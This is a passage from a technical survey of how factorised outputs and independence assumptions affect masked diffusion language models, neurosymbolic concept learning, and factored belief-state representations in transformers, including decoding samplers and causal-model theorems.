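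Li, Shao and colleagues measured how much a factorised output worsens predictions by using LLaDA in two ways on a collection of mathematical problems and solutions. Perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the true text a higher probability, was much lower when LLaDA predicted the hidden tokens one after another than when it predicted them all in one step. Both results come from the same network, so the difference reflects the form of the output and not what the network has learned. The researchers also tested a smaller diffusion model, SEDD, on Wikipedia text. The log-likelihood of the true continuations was about −14 with factorised outputs, and between −4 and −3 with two methods that model the dependencies.

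Task accuracy also falls with fewer passes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA solved 71% with 256 passes and 32% with 64. The answers could be up to 512 tokens long, so with 64 passes the model filled in up to eight tokens at a time.

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight diffusion models, of up to 100 billion parameters, with autoregressive models on 58 benchmarks. The diffusion models still trailed autoregressive models of similar size. Those that came close usually worked in small blocks. One of them, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, used blocks of four tokens and filled in only the token it was most confident about in each pass, which removed the parallelism that was the reason for using diffusion.

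Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to dependence error. Their observations of a 100-billion-parameter model fit this account: the tokens it most often filled in together were line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases, which are nearly certain from the context and so depend little on each other. But the compared models also differ in their training, and other kinds of error are possible. In *DOS*, Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026) had LLaDA fill in one token per pass, so that no two tokens were treated as independent. It solved 32% of GSM8K when it always chose the most confident position, and 84% when it chose the position whose attention was most concentrated on tokens already filled in. With a perfect model, every order would sample from the same distribution. Since there was no parallel decoding, the 52-point gap must come from prediction errors that some orders expose more than others,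 and a benchmark score alone doesn't separate these from dependence error.

### Choosing tokens that are safe to decode together

One remedy keeps the factorised output and restricts it to groups of tokens for which it is nearly true. The crudest version relies on confidence. The joint entropy of a group is at least as large as the largest entropy of any one member, so

$$T(Y_1, \ldots, Y_k \mid x) \le \sum_i H(Y_i \mid x) - \max_i H(Y_i \mid x).$$

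Ben-Hamu and colleagues' EB-Sampler, as Sahin and colleagues describe it, adds positions to a group as long as the right-hand side stays under a budget. This limits the dependence error without measuring any dependence. But the bound is often loose. Two uncertain but unrelated words, such as the names of two minor characters, use up the budget even though decoding them together would do no harm.

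Better selection requires an estimate of which positions depend on each other. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, train a small add-on module, DEMASK, to provide one. For each pair of hidden positions, DEMASK estimates how much the distribution at position i would change, on average, if the model learned the token at position j. The size of the change is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Each decoding step then runs as follows.

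1. One pass of the network gives the token distributions, and the module gives the pairwise dependencies.
2. The group starts with the leftmost hidden position.
3. Among the positions whose top token has a high enough probability, the sampler finds the one with the smallest total dependence on the group.
4. If adding it keeps the running total of dependence within a limit τ, it joins the group and step 3 repeats. Otherwise the sampler fills in the whole group at once.

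In the "San Diego" example, the second word is "Diego" with probability 0.6, which raises the chance of "San" by 0.4, and "York" with probability 0.4, which lowers it by 0.6. The dependence is the average size of these changes, 0.48. This is also the rate of impossible places in the table. Any limit below 0.48 would put the two words in separate passes.

Ringel and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the model's joint distribution and the factorised one is at most τ if the dependencies are accurate and *sub-additive*. Dependencies are sub-additive if several tokens together never influence another token by more than the sum of their separate influences. Two fair coins and a third token recording whether they differ violate this assumption, so the sampler could fill in all three at once and produce inconsistent values half of the time. Ringel and colleagues report that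 the assumption holds in practice on a collection of instruction-following data. On Dream, DEMASK was 1.7 to 2.2 times faster than ordinary decoding, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of samplers based on confidence or on the stability of predictions.

The sampler PUNT runs the network again to test for dependence directly. Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, describe the steps:

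1. Draw a candidate token for every hidden position and rank the positions by confidence.
2. Split the ranked list in half. Fill in the candidates of the more confident half, run the network, and see how far the predictions in the other half move.
3. Drop every position whose prediction moved by more than a threshold.
4. Repeat with finer splits, running all the tests of one level in a single pass.

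With 64 hidden positions this takes six test passes, however many tokens survive. PUNT catches the three-coin case if both coins are in the half it fills in, because it reveals them together. But it assumes that if a set of tokens leaves a prediction unchanged, so does every part of the set, and this can fail. Suppose the tokens are the three variables of Generator 1 and the candidates for the signals are X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. Together they leave C at even odds, so C passes the test. The next round drops X₂, because it depends on X₁. The sampler then commits C and X₁ together, although X₁ = 1 alone should have moved C to 0.9. Azangulov and colleagues give evidence that the assumption approximately holds for real transformers.

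PUNT's reported accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, is up to 16% higher than that of other samplers, including one that decodes one token at a time. Decoding one token at a time introduces no dependence error, so PUNT's advantage over it must have another source, probably a better order of generation.

Attention weights can indicate dependencies with less extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, draw an edge between two hidden positions if their mutual attention exceeds a threshold, then decode a set of positions with no edges between them. To test this, they trained a small model on sequences of five random digits and four sums of neighbouring digits, so that the true dependencies were known. A pair of positions with a real edge had higher attention than a pair without one 93% of the time.

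Two tokens can be dependent at that step even if there is no edge between them. In Generator 1, the signals have no edge between them but are dependent until C is known. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such indirect dependence is negligible in language. Their sampler also prioritizes positions with many edges, so here it would decode C first and avoid the error.

Sahin and colleagues' sampler, ADAS, makes attention a penalty instead of a prohibition. A candidate i has the score

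$$c_i - \alpha \sum_{s \in S} A_{is}\,(1 - c_s),$$

where S is the group so far, c is the probability of a position's top token, A is attention and α is 40. A candidate with confidence 0.95 that gives 5% of its attention to a chosen position with confidence 0.7 loses 40 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.6, and falls behind a less confident candidate with no such link.

To test whether attention tracks dependence in LLaDA and Dream, researchers revealed one token and measured how much the predictions for seven others changed. Within a single decoding state, the average rank correlation between attention and this change was only 0.20 to 0.44, depending on the model and the task. Weighting attention by the revealed token's uncertainty gave correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 over all pairs. Part of this higher correlation is expected, because revealing a token that was already certain can't change the other predictions.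 Still, when ADAS replaced the usual ranking in three existing samplers, accuracy with few passes rose by an average of 9.11 and 10.46 percentage points, at the same number of passes.

These samplers can only find independence that already exists, so if all the remaining tokens depend strongly on one another, a careful sampler has to decode them one at a time.

### Adding a joint output layer

The other remedy changes the output. A full table for two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 2.5 billion probabilities for every prediction, so the output must have a more compact form. Li, Shao and colleagues' system, CoDD, multiplies the network's factorised prediction by a second distribution that contains dependencies:

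$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\omega}(y) \prod_i q_i(y_i \mid x).$$

The distribution p_ω is a *probabilistic circuit*, which builds a joint distribution from single-token distributions by multiplying and mixing them. Every multiplication must combine distributions over different tokens. This condition makes it possible to compute Z in one sweep through the circuit instead of summing over all possible texts.

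A tiny circuit that mixes two patterns in equal parts is enough for the two missing words. One pattern favors "San" then "Diego", and the other favors "New" then "York". Within a pattern, each favored word has probability 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 goes to the other word for that position. The network's marginals are 0.6 and 0.4 as before.

1. For each pattern and position, add up the pattern's probability times the network's probability over the two words. The first pattern gives 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 at both positions, and the second gives 0.41.
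2. Multiply across positions, which gives 0.348 and 0.168.
3. Average the two patterns to get Z = 0.258.
4. To sample, choose a pattern with odds of 0.348 to 0.168, then choose each word separately within that pattern.

| Words | True probability | Network alone | Network and circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.631 |
| New York | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.281 |
| San York | 0 | 0.24 | 0.044 |
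| New Diego | 0 | 0.24 | 0.044 |

The probability of an impossible place falls from 48% to 9%. But "New York" now has too low a probability, because San Diego's higher probability counts twice, once for each word. A network trained together with the circuit could learn to correct this by outputting about 0.55 instead of 0.6. Li, Shao and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained only the circuit, which took about three GPU hours.

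The circuit is a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states with one state per token. It covers 32 tokens at a time, and each state has 1,024 possible values. Given the input, any dependence between the left and right parts of the window has to pass through one of these states, so the layer can represent at most 10 bits of it. That is plenty for matching the two words of "San Diego", but it may not be enough for a line of algebra that must agree with the line before it.

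The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved:

| Model | 256 passes | 128 passes | 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 71.3 | 64.2 | 32.4 |
| LLaDA with CoDD | 72.6 | 65.9 | 34.7 |
| Dream | 71.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| Dream with CoDD | 74.8 | 67.0 | 56.4 |

Dream's large gain of 22 points depends on the decoding method. In these runs, LLaDA worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens, while Dream could fill in positions anywhere in the text. When Dream also worked in blocks, CoDD added only 0.9 points at 64 passes. CoDD made a few other results slightly worse. It increased running time by 4% to 5% for Dream and by up to 13% for LLaDA.

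When 80% or more of the tokens were still hidden, CoDD's circuit lowered the probability assigned to the true text, so the system switches it off until enough of the text is visible. Li, Shao and colleagues suggest that dependencies change from broad and abstract to local and rigid as the text fills in, while the circuit stays the same. They propose letting the network adjust the circuit to its input, but leave this to future work.

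### Concepts combined by a logical rule

Factorised outputs also appear in *neurosymbolic* systems, in which a network predicts concepts and a logical rule combines them. The concepts often have no labels, so the network learns only from whether its predictions satisfy the rule or give the right final answer.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a traffic light as their example. The network outputs one probability that the red light is on and another that the green light is on, and the rule forbids both at once. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. With independent predictions, this is

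$$-\log\big(1 - p(\text{red})\,p(\text{green})\big).$$

The loss reaches zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. Suppose glare hides which of the two lights is on. The right prediction gives "only red" and "only green" a probability of one half each. Independent outputs of one half would put a quarter of the probability on "both", which the rule forbids, and a quarter on "neither". Training to satisfy the rule therefore pushes the network to give one of the lights a zero probability of being on, without any evidence about which.

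An *implicant* of a rule is a set of values for some of the concepts that guarantees the rule whatever values the other concepts take. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, in general, independent predictions satisfy a rule with certainty exactly when the values they are certain about form an implicant. Independent predictions give positive probability to every combination of values for the concepts they leave open, so the rule is certain to hold only if it permits all of those combinations. This means the values predicted with certainty must guarantee the rule by themselves.

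The same result explains why training can get stuck. Consider two images of digits whose sum is known to be 3. The permitted pairs are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and changing one digit of a permitted pair always breaks the rule. So the independent predictions that satisfy the rule are four isolated points, and any gradual change from one to another has to pass through predictions with a higher loss. For an output that can represent every joint distribution, the loss is convex in the predicted probabilities and the solutions form one connected set. (This concerns the space of predictions. The loss as a function of the network's weights can be irregular in either case.)

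### Right answers from wrong concepts

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong reading of the concepts that still gives the right final answers. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to treat pedestrians as red lights, since both mean "stop". The error is harmless until someone reuses the concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. In another example, a network is given images of three digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every image as zero.

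*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) connects shortcuts to factorised outputs. The network is given two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gives the same answers, so the training data cannot determine which reading is right. All 20 training runs learned to predict whether the digits differ, but 11 of them had learned the swapped reading, with high confidence.

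If two binary digits are known to differ but either could be the 1, a network should assign (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each. Independent outputs cannot represent this, because giving each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1 assigns a quarter to all four pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1). The prediction then no longer reflects that the digits differ.

This case differs from "San Diego" in that a clear image fixes both digits, so the true distribution of the concepts given the image has no dependence and a factorised output can represent it exactly. But a factorised output can't represent a learner's justified uncertainty about which reading is correct. That uncertainty links the two digits, because a swap affects both.

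Van Krieken and colleagues' 2025 paper generalises the example. For each true combination of concepts, they collect all the combinations that the readings under consideration would turn it into, and call this the *confusion set*. A network that keeps every reading open must give positive probability to every combination in the confusion set and to no others. If the network's outputs are independent, the combinations with positive probability form a grid, in which some concepts are fixed and the rest vary freely. Such a network can therefore keep every reading open only if the confusion set is a grid and every combination in it satisfies the rule. For the two different digits, the confusion set is {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, which has only two of the four combinations needed for a grid.

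A stricter theorem applies when a network must be able to assign any weights to the readings. Independent outputs can do this only if each confusion set contains a single combination, or two that differ in exactly one concept. With two or more free concepts, some weightings make them dependent.

Rules in which the final answer depends only on the first concept do pass the test. The data then give no information about the second concept, and a network can represent certainty about the first and doubt about the second. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules of no practical interest.

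A network with a joint output can express the doubt, but it still has to learn to do so in training. Van Krieken and colleagues compared three kinds of output, including "joint", which gives a probability to each of the four combinations, and "autoregressive", which predicts the second digit given the first. The standard loss is the one described above, and the uniform loss rewards spreading probability evenly over all the combinations the answer permits. The calibration error measures how far the network's confidence in its concepts is from its accuracy.

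| Output and loss | Answers correct (%) | Calibration error of the concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.8 | 55.0 |
| Joint, standard | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| Autoregressive, standard | 99.9 | 55.0 |
| Independent, uniform | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| Joint, uniform | 99.7 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, uniform | 99.9 | 10.2 |

With the standard loss, the more expressive outputs were about as overconfident as the independent ones. Only a joint or autoregressive output with the uniform loss gave both correct answers and reasonable uncertainty about the concepts. An earlier method, BEARS, instead averages several independent networks that have learned different readings. An average of factorised predictions is generally not factorised, so it can represent the link between the digits.

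### Is independence really the problem?

Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires disputed the 2024 results in *Independence is not an issue in neurosymbolic AI* (2025). According to van Krieken and colleagues, they argue that the 2024 analysis looks at a single input with a single rule, which isn't how people usually train these systems. They argue that expressive outputs are also drawn towards overconfident solutions, and report that on a digit version of the traffic-light problem, independent outputs learned the right concepts while a joint output failed.

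In that problem the answer is 0 if both digits are 1, and 1 otherwise. Van Krieken and colleagues repeated the comparison and confirmed the result. With the standard loss, independent outputs identified 99.9% of the concepts correctly and the joint output 69.3%. They explain that this problem contains no shortcut for independent networks. Whenever the answer is 0, both digits must be 1, so those pairs serve as labelled examples of a 1. Once the network recognises a 1, it can learn what a 0 looks like from the pairs that contain one of each. The joint output treats the four combinations as unrelated categories, so it can't transfer what it learned about a 1 in one combination to the others.

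Treating the digits separately is a useful assumption when the data can identify them, but it leads to unjustified certainty when the data can't. An autoregressive output did well on both problems, but it needed a different loss for each. With the standard loss, it got 99.9% of the concepts right on the traffic-light digits but had the worst overconfidence on the digits that can be swapped. The uniform loss fixed the overconfidence but lowered accuracy on the traffic-light digits to 88.8%. Someone choosing between the two losses would need to know in advance whether the problem contains a shortcut.

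The sceptics also argue that languages such as DeepProbLog, which combine neural predictions with logical rules, can express dependent concepts because a program can build them from independent random choices. Generator 1 produces its correlated signals in this way. For the traffic light, the network could make a single choice between "red", "green" and "neither" instead of two separate yes-or-no predictions, and it could then express doubt between red and green. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but reply that adding such choices means giving up the independence assumption as they define it, and that people usually evaluate these systems with fixed programs that don't include them.

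Marra and colleagues take a similar view in their 2026 paper, which lists "symbolic concepts must be independent" among the misconceptions about the field. They write that independence is "a modelling choice, not a general requirement". Several existing systems let concepts depend on one another directly. In their view, van Krieken and colleagues' theorems hold wherever a system imposes the factorisation and don't count against neurosymbolic methods that don't impose it. To tell whether a particular system makes the assumption, one therefore has to check which quantities the network predicts separately and whether the rules give the concepts built from them any shared causes, rather than go by the name of the language or architecture.

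## Testing whether hidden layers keep independent factors apart

A designer who chooses a factorised output builds in an assumption of independence, but doesn't prescribe how the hidden layers store information. A network trained on data with several hidden causes could therefore store information about them in different ways. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) derived what two of these ways would look like and trained transformers to see which one appears.

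### Belief states

The data come from variants of the *hidden Markov model*, a generator that emits a token at each step as its hidden state changes at random. The best prediction of the next token uses the *belief state*, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given all the tokens so far. With three hidden states, the belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

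Each new token x moves the belief state. Let η be the belief state written as a row of probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j, starting from state i. The update is Bayes' rule applied once per token:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to one. Shai and colleagues call η a *predictive vector*, because they include generators whose latent state is not a distribution over separate states. Two token sequences with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions about everything that follows.

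The points that η can reach form a pattern, often a fractal, called the generator's *belief-state geometry*. Researchers test for this detailed pattern by fitting a linear regression from a network's activations to the true belief states and checking whether the pattern reappears. Experiments in 2024 found such patterns in small transformers, which receive only tokens, not the generator's hidden states.

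### Joint and factored representations

Suppose the hidden state consists of two fair coins, and each token is a pair of signals, one per coin, each correct with probability 0.9. After the token (1, 1), a *joint representation* encodes a probability for every combination of coin values: 0.81 for two ones, 0.09 for each mixed pair and 0.01 for two zeros. A *factored representation* encodes only the probability that each coin is 1, which is 0.9 for both, in separate subspaces. Multiplying the coins' separate probabilities recovers the joint ones.

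This works whenever the table for each token is a tensor product, which means that the entry for a combination of states is the product of one entry per factor. The factors then update separately:

$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\,(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}) = (\eta_1 T_1^{(x)}) \otimes (\eta_2 T_2^{(x)}).$$

If the beliefs start out independent, they stay independent after every token, and the factored representation loses no information. This requires the factors to be independent given the tokens, which plain independence doesn't guarantee. In Generator 2, the causes are independent, but once X = 1, evidence for one is evidence against another. A factored representation therefore has the same limitation there as a factorised output.

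The two representations differ greatly in size. A distribution over three states has two free numbers, because the three probabilities sum to one. Five such factors have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so:

$$\text{joint: } 3^5 - 1 = 242 \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } 5 \times (3 - 1) = 10.$$

With ten factors the counts would be 59,048 and 20.

When the factors are independent given the tokens, the joint beliefs also have only ten degrees of freedom, but they lie on a curved surface that spans all 242 dimensions. The factored representation flattens that surface. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can therefore be used to distinguish the two representations. Capturing 95% of the variance takes 135 directions for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one.

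### The design of the test

Shai and colleagues combined five small generators, three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk. Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three states and three possible signals. Bloch Walk emits one of four signals, and its latent state is a point in a disc. Both have a three-dimensional latent space, in which two numbers specify the state.

At each step the five signals merge into a single token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the total to 433 tokens. The tokens are bare integers, so a network has to learn from their statistics alone that each one stands for five signals.

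The main network was a 4-layer transformer of width 120, trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight. It was too narrow to hold even the 135 main directions of the joint representation, so its results can't show whether training favors one form over the other. A network of width 480 is the more important test because it had room for all 242 dimensions, and it gave qualitatively similar results. Lengthening the sequences to 33 and 101 tokens also made no meaningful difference.

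| Data | Does factoring lose information? | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors | No | 11 |
| A chain in which each factor depends on the earlier ones | No | 10 |
| Independent factors sent through a noisy channel | Yes | About 10 early on, then more at higher noise |

### Independent factors and the dependency chain

When the five factors were independent, a linear regression recovered the geometry of all five from the last layer's activations. Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the activations' variance from about 100 to 11. After training, even the token embedding, the table that turns each integer into a vector before the first layer, grouped the tokens by their five hidden signals.

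A low dimension count doesn't prove that each factor has a subspace of its own. To check this, Shai and colleagues used a *vary-one* test:

1. Fix the signals of four factors and generate many sequences in which only the fifth factor varies.
2. Subtract the average activation, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
3. Repeat this for many settings of the fixed factors, pool the results, and find the main directions of the remaining variation.
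4. Do the same for every factor and compare the resulting subspaces.

The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the pooled data needed 12. Shai and colleagues read this small difference as approximate orthogonality, but the comparison only tests whether the subspaces share directions. Two lines that meet at an angle of 10 degrees also span two dimensions together. Their other measure does test the angles:

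$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \cos^2 \theta_i,$$

where the θᵢ are the principal angles between two subspaces and d is the dimension of the smaller one. The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. During training it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only in the first two directions of each subspace. Two directions per factor is what the theory predicts.

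In the dependency chain, the signals of earlier factors change how later factors behave, so the factors' states become correlated. But the token reveals every signal, so the beliefs remain independent given the tokens, and the network again converged to a factored representation. Separate subspaces can therefore appear even when one cause influences another, provided that the influence passes through something the network observes, so they are not evidence that the causes are unrelated.

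Results were weaker for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. A simple recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one of width 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, spread their activations over more dimensions even at width 32. Linear regression still recovered all five factors in every network. A simple recurrent network of width 256, which had room for the joint representation, also ended up much closer to the factored one.

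### Noise that breaks the independence

In the third regime, a noisy channel replaces each token with a random one with probability ε. Beliefs about different factors then become correlated because they all depend on whether the token was genuine, which is unknown. The two coins illustrate this for ε = 0.5, with the replacement drawn uniformly from the four possible tokens.

| Coins | Belief after (1, 1) without noise | Belief with noise | Product of the separate beliefs with noise |
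|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If the first coin were 0, the token would probably be noise, so it would be weaker evidence about the second coin. The probability that the second coin is 1 would be 0.57, compared with 0.76 if the first coin were 1. A factored representation gives 0.70 in both cases.

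Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels ε from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. For ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to the factored form. At 0.1 and above, the activations later spread into more dimensions and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the variance was still distributed more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

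Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that they tend to learn factored solutions even when these are less accurate. The early collapse is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the coin example with ε = 0.5, a token carries 0.263 bits of information about the two coins, and the separate beliefs capture 0.237 bits, or 90%. Training that picks up the largest gains first would therefore pass through a factored stage even without a bias towards factoring. A sharper test would use data in which the correlations between factors matter as much for prediction as the factors themselves.

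Part of the preference may also come from the output layer. For independent factors, the log probability of a token is a sum with one term per factor:

$$\log q(x) = \sum_n \log q_n(z_n),$$

where zₙ is the signal of factor n. The output layer adds up scores before the softmax, so separate contributions from each factor are all it needs. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements just below this layer. The grouping in the token embedding suggests that factoring is not confined to the top of the network, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, since training shapes the embedding through the same output.

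A threshold of 95% of the variance could also miss correlations between factors if the network stores them in directions that vary little.

### From synthetic tokens to language models

These experiments used small networks and favourable data. Every token contained a separate signal from each factor, whereas real causes often compete to explain the same observation. The beliefs about each factor also corresponded one-to-one with the probabilities of its next signal, so the experiments don't show whether a network tracks a hidden state or only its own next prediction.

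In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this second problem in six openly available language models. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without any further training. For 40 such generators, a linear regression from the activations at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states, and almost none when they shuffled the belief states. For most generators in two of the four families, the activations also contained more information about the belief states than the next-token probabilities could supply. For Mess3, no linear test can separate the belief states from the next-token probabilities.

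The percentages are high partly because, in three of the four families, belief states calculated from short stretches of recent letters were surprisingly easy to decode, even from sequences without longer-range structure. The difference between real and simplified sequences, which the theory predicts, is more informative than the raw percentages.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to correspond to a different belief state. The models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is evidence that the models use the information, although the shift could come from the part of the belief state that determines the next-token probabilities.

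Balcells and colleagues drew each prompt from a single generator, so their study doesn't test whether language models keep several factors apart. They leave factored generators to future work. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers co-wrote the study and also worked on the factoring experiments, so it is not independent support for those experiments. No independent replication of the factoring result seems to have appeared as of October 2026.

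The evidence from ordinary text is also inconclusive. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking documents while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The choice of direction followed a hidden random walk around a ring of eight states. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on the documents, learned to track the hidden state. A linear regression explained 49% of the variance in the ideal belief state, but it explained 41% for a control network whose training text jumped between the states in no particular order. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the current state, and only the eight-percentage-point difference suggests that the network learned the ring's structure.

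The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the right order. Jerpelea points out that this could be an artefact, because activations just after a switch may still carry traces of the neighbouring state. He therefore repeated the analysis on text from before the first switch in each document. The ring no longer stood out in the main directions of variation, but one plane still contained it, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The experiment is closer to a realistic test because text has many other hidden variables, but it doesn't measure whether the planted variable has a subspace of its own.

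*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for belief-like shapes without planting any first. It grouped features found by sparse autoencoders into 13 candidate clusters. Only a few clusters had shapes in which position predicted more than the individual features did, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how language models represent the mean and the spread of a sequence of numbers. It finds that adding the separate patterns for each does not reproduce the pattern for both. In these data, beliefs about the mean and the spread are dependent, because a larger spread leaves the mean less certain. A factored representation would therefore lose information, so the finding is not evidence that networks fail to separate independent factors.

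Shai and colleagues expect large models to be under extreme pressure to factor their representations, since no network is wide enough to represent every combination of the world's hidden states. This is a good argument against a full joint representation, but it doesn't show that large models keep each factor in a separate subspace, because a network can also save space by tracking some factors badly or by mixing them.

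### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured* and *entangled* representations. Fractured means that several disconnected mechanisms do the work of one, and entangled means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The paper's ideal is instead a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and separate abilities stay separate.

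Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the inputs cover a flat image, each hidden unit's activations over all inputs also form an image, so a reader can see what every unit computes.

One such network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of variants. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an ordinary layered one. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error. The new network drew an effectively identical skull.

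The networks differed greatly inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained one, the two halves of the picture became symmetric only at the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the width of the mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorted the picture in no recognisably meaningful way.

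The trained network could still contain the same features in combinations of units instead of single units. To check, Kumar and colleagues examined the principal components of each layer and changed the weights in random directions. Neither method revealed orderly structure in the trained network, while the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. The disorder also persisted in networks with standard rectifier units.

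The skull example proves that a network's outputs don't determine its internal structure, even when they are correct for every possible input. It is much less clear whether large models resemble the trained skull network. That network was trained on one picture, so nothing in its training favoured features that apply to skulls in general. Picbreeder's visitors, by contrast, kept selecting pictures whose variants were worth exploring, which may have favoured networks that vary in orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they leave that experiment to others.

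The evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed to do the same with words. Such failures fit the hypothesis, but they could also have other causes. For example, replacing words, unlike replacing numbers, can make a sentence ungrammatical. Kumar and colleagues note that a later model's success doesn't show that its mechanisms have become unified, which makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour alone.

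The two papers measure different things, although Shai and colleagues describe their results as a reason for optimism about representations. Shai and colleagues look at where activations store beliefs about each factor, and Kumar and colleagues look at how the weights compute an output. A network could keep its beliefs about five factors in five separate subspaces and still update one of those beliefs by several redundant mechanisms. The training data also differ, because the synthetic sequences recombine the factors in every possible way, which rewards a network for treating them separately, while a single picture contains one fixed combination of features.

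*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects the hypothesis to causality. It argues that tests on ordinary data largely miss fractured and entangled representations, because two networks can match on all observed data and still predict different effects of an intervention. Testing a network under interventions may therefore reveal more about what it has learned.

### Causal models recovered from behaviour

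In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about such performance. They define an *agent* as any system that makes a decision based on observations and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A classifier, for example, is an agent whose decision is a label. An agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible expected score.

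The world changes through *local interventions*, which each change one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or flipping it. A mixture applies several interventions with given probabilities. According to the theorem, for almost all environments, the best decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the score. Anyone who knew those decisions could work out the data graph, including its hidden variables.

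The proof looks for the points at which the best decision changes, and a small example shows why they are informative. A hospital system decides whether to isolate a patient. It scores 1 for isolating an infected patient or leaving an uninfected one alone, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an unvaccinated patient is infected with probability p = 0.3, and an outbreak then infects each patient with probability m regardless of anything else. The total probability of infection is m + (1 − m)p, and the best decision switches to isolation when this reaches one half. If the switch happens at m*, then

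$$p = \frac{0.5 - m^*}{1 - m^*}.$$

An ideal system would switch at m* = 0.286, and an observer could calculate from this that p = 0.3. If vaccination lowers the risk to 0.1, the system switches at 0.444 for vaccinated patients. The difference shows that vaccination affects infection. Forcing a patient's temperature up or down would not change the switching point, because fever is an effect of infection and not a cause. The system's decisions therefore reveal the direction of causation between fever and infection, which their joint distribution does not determine.

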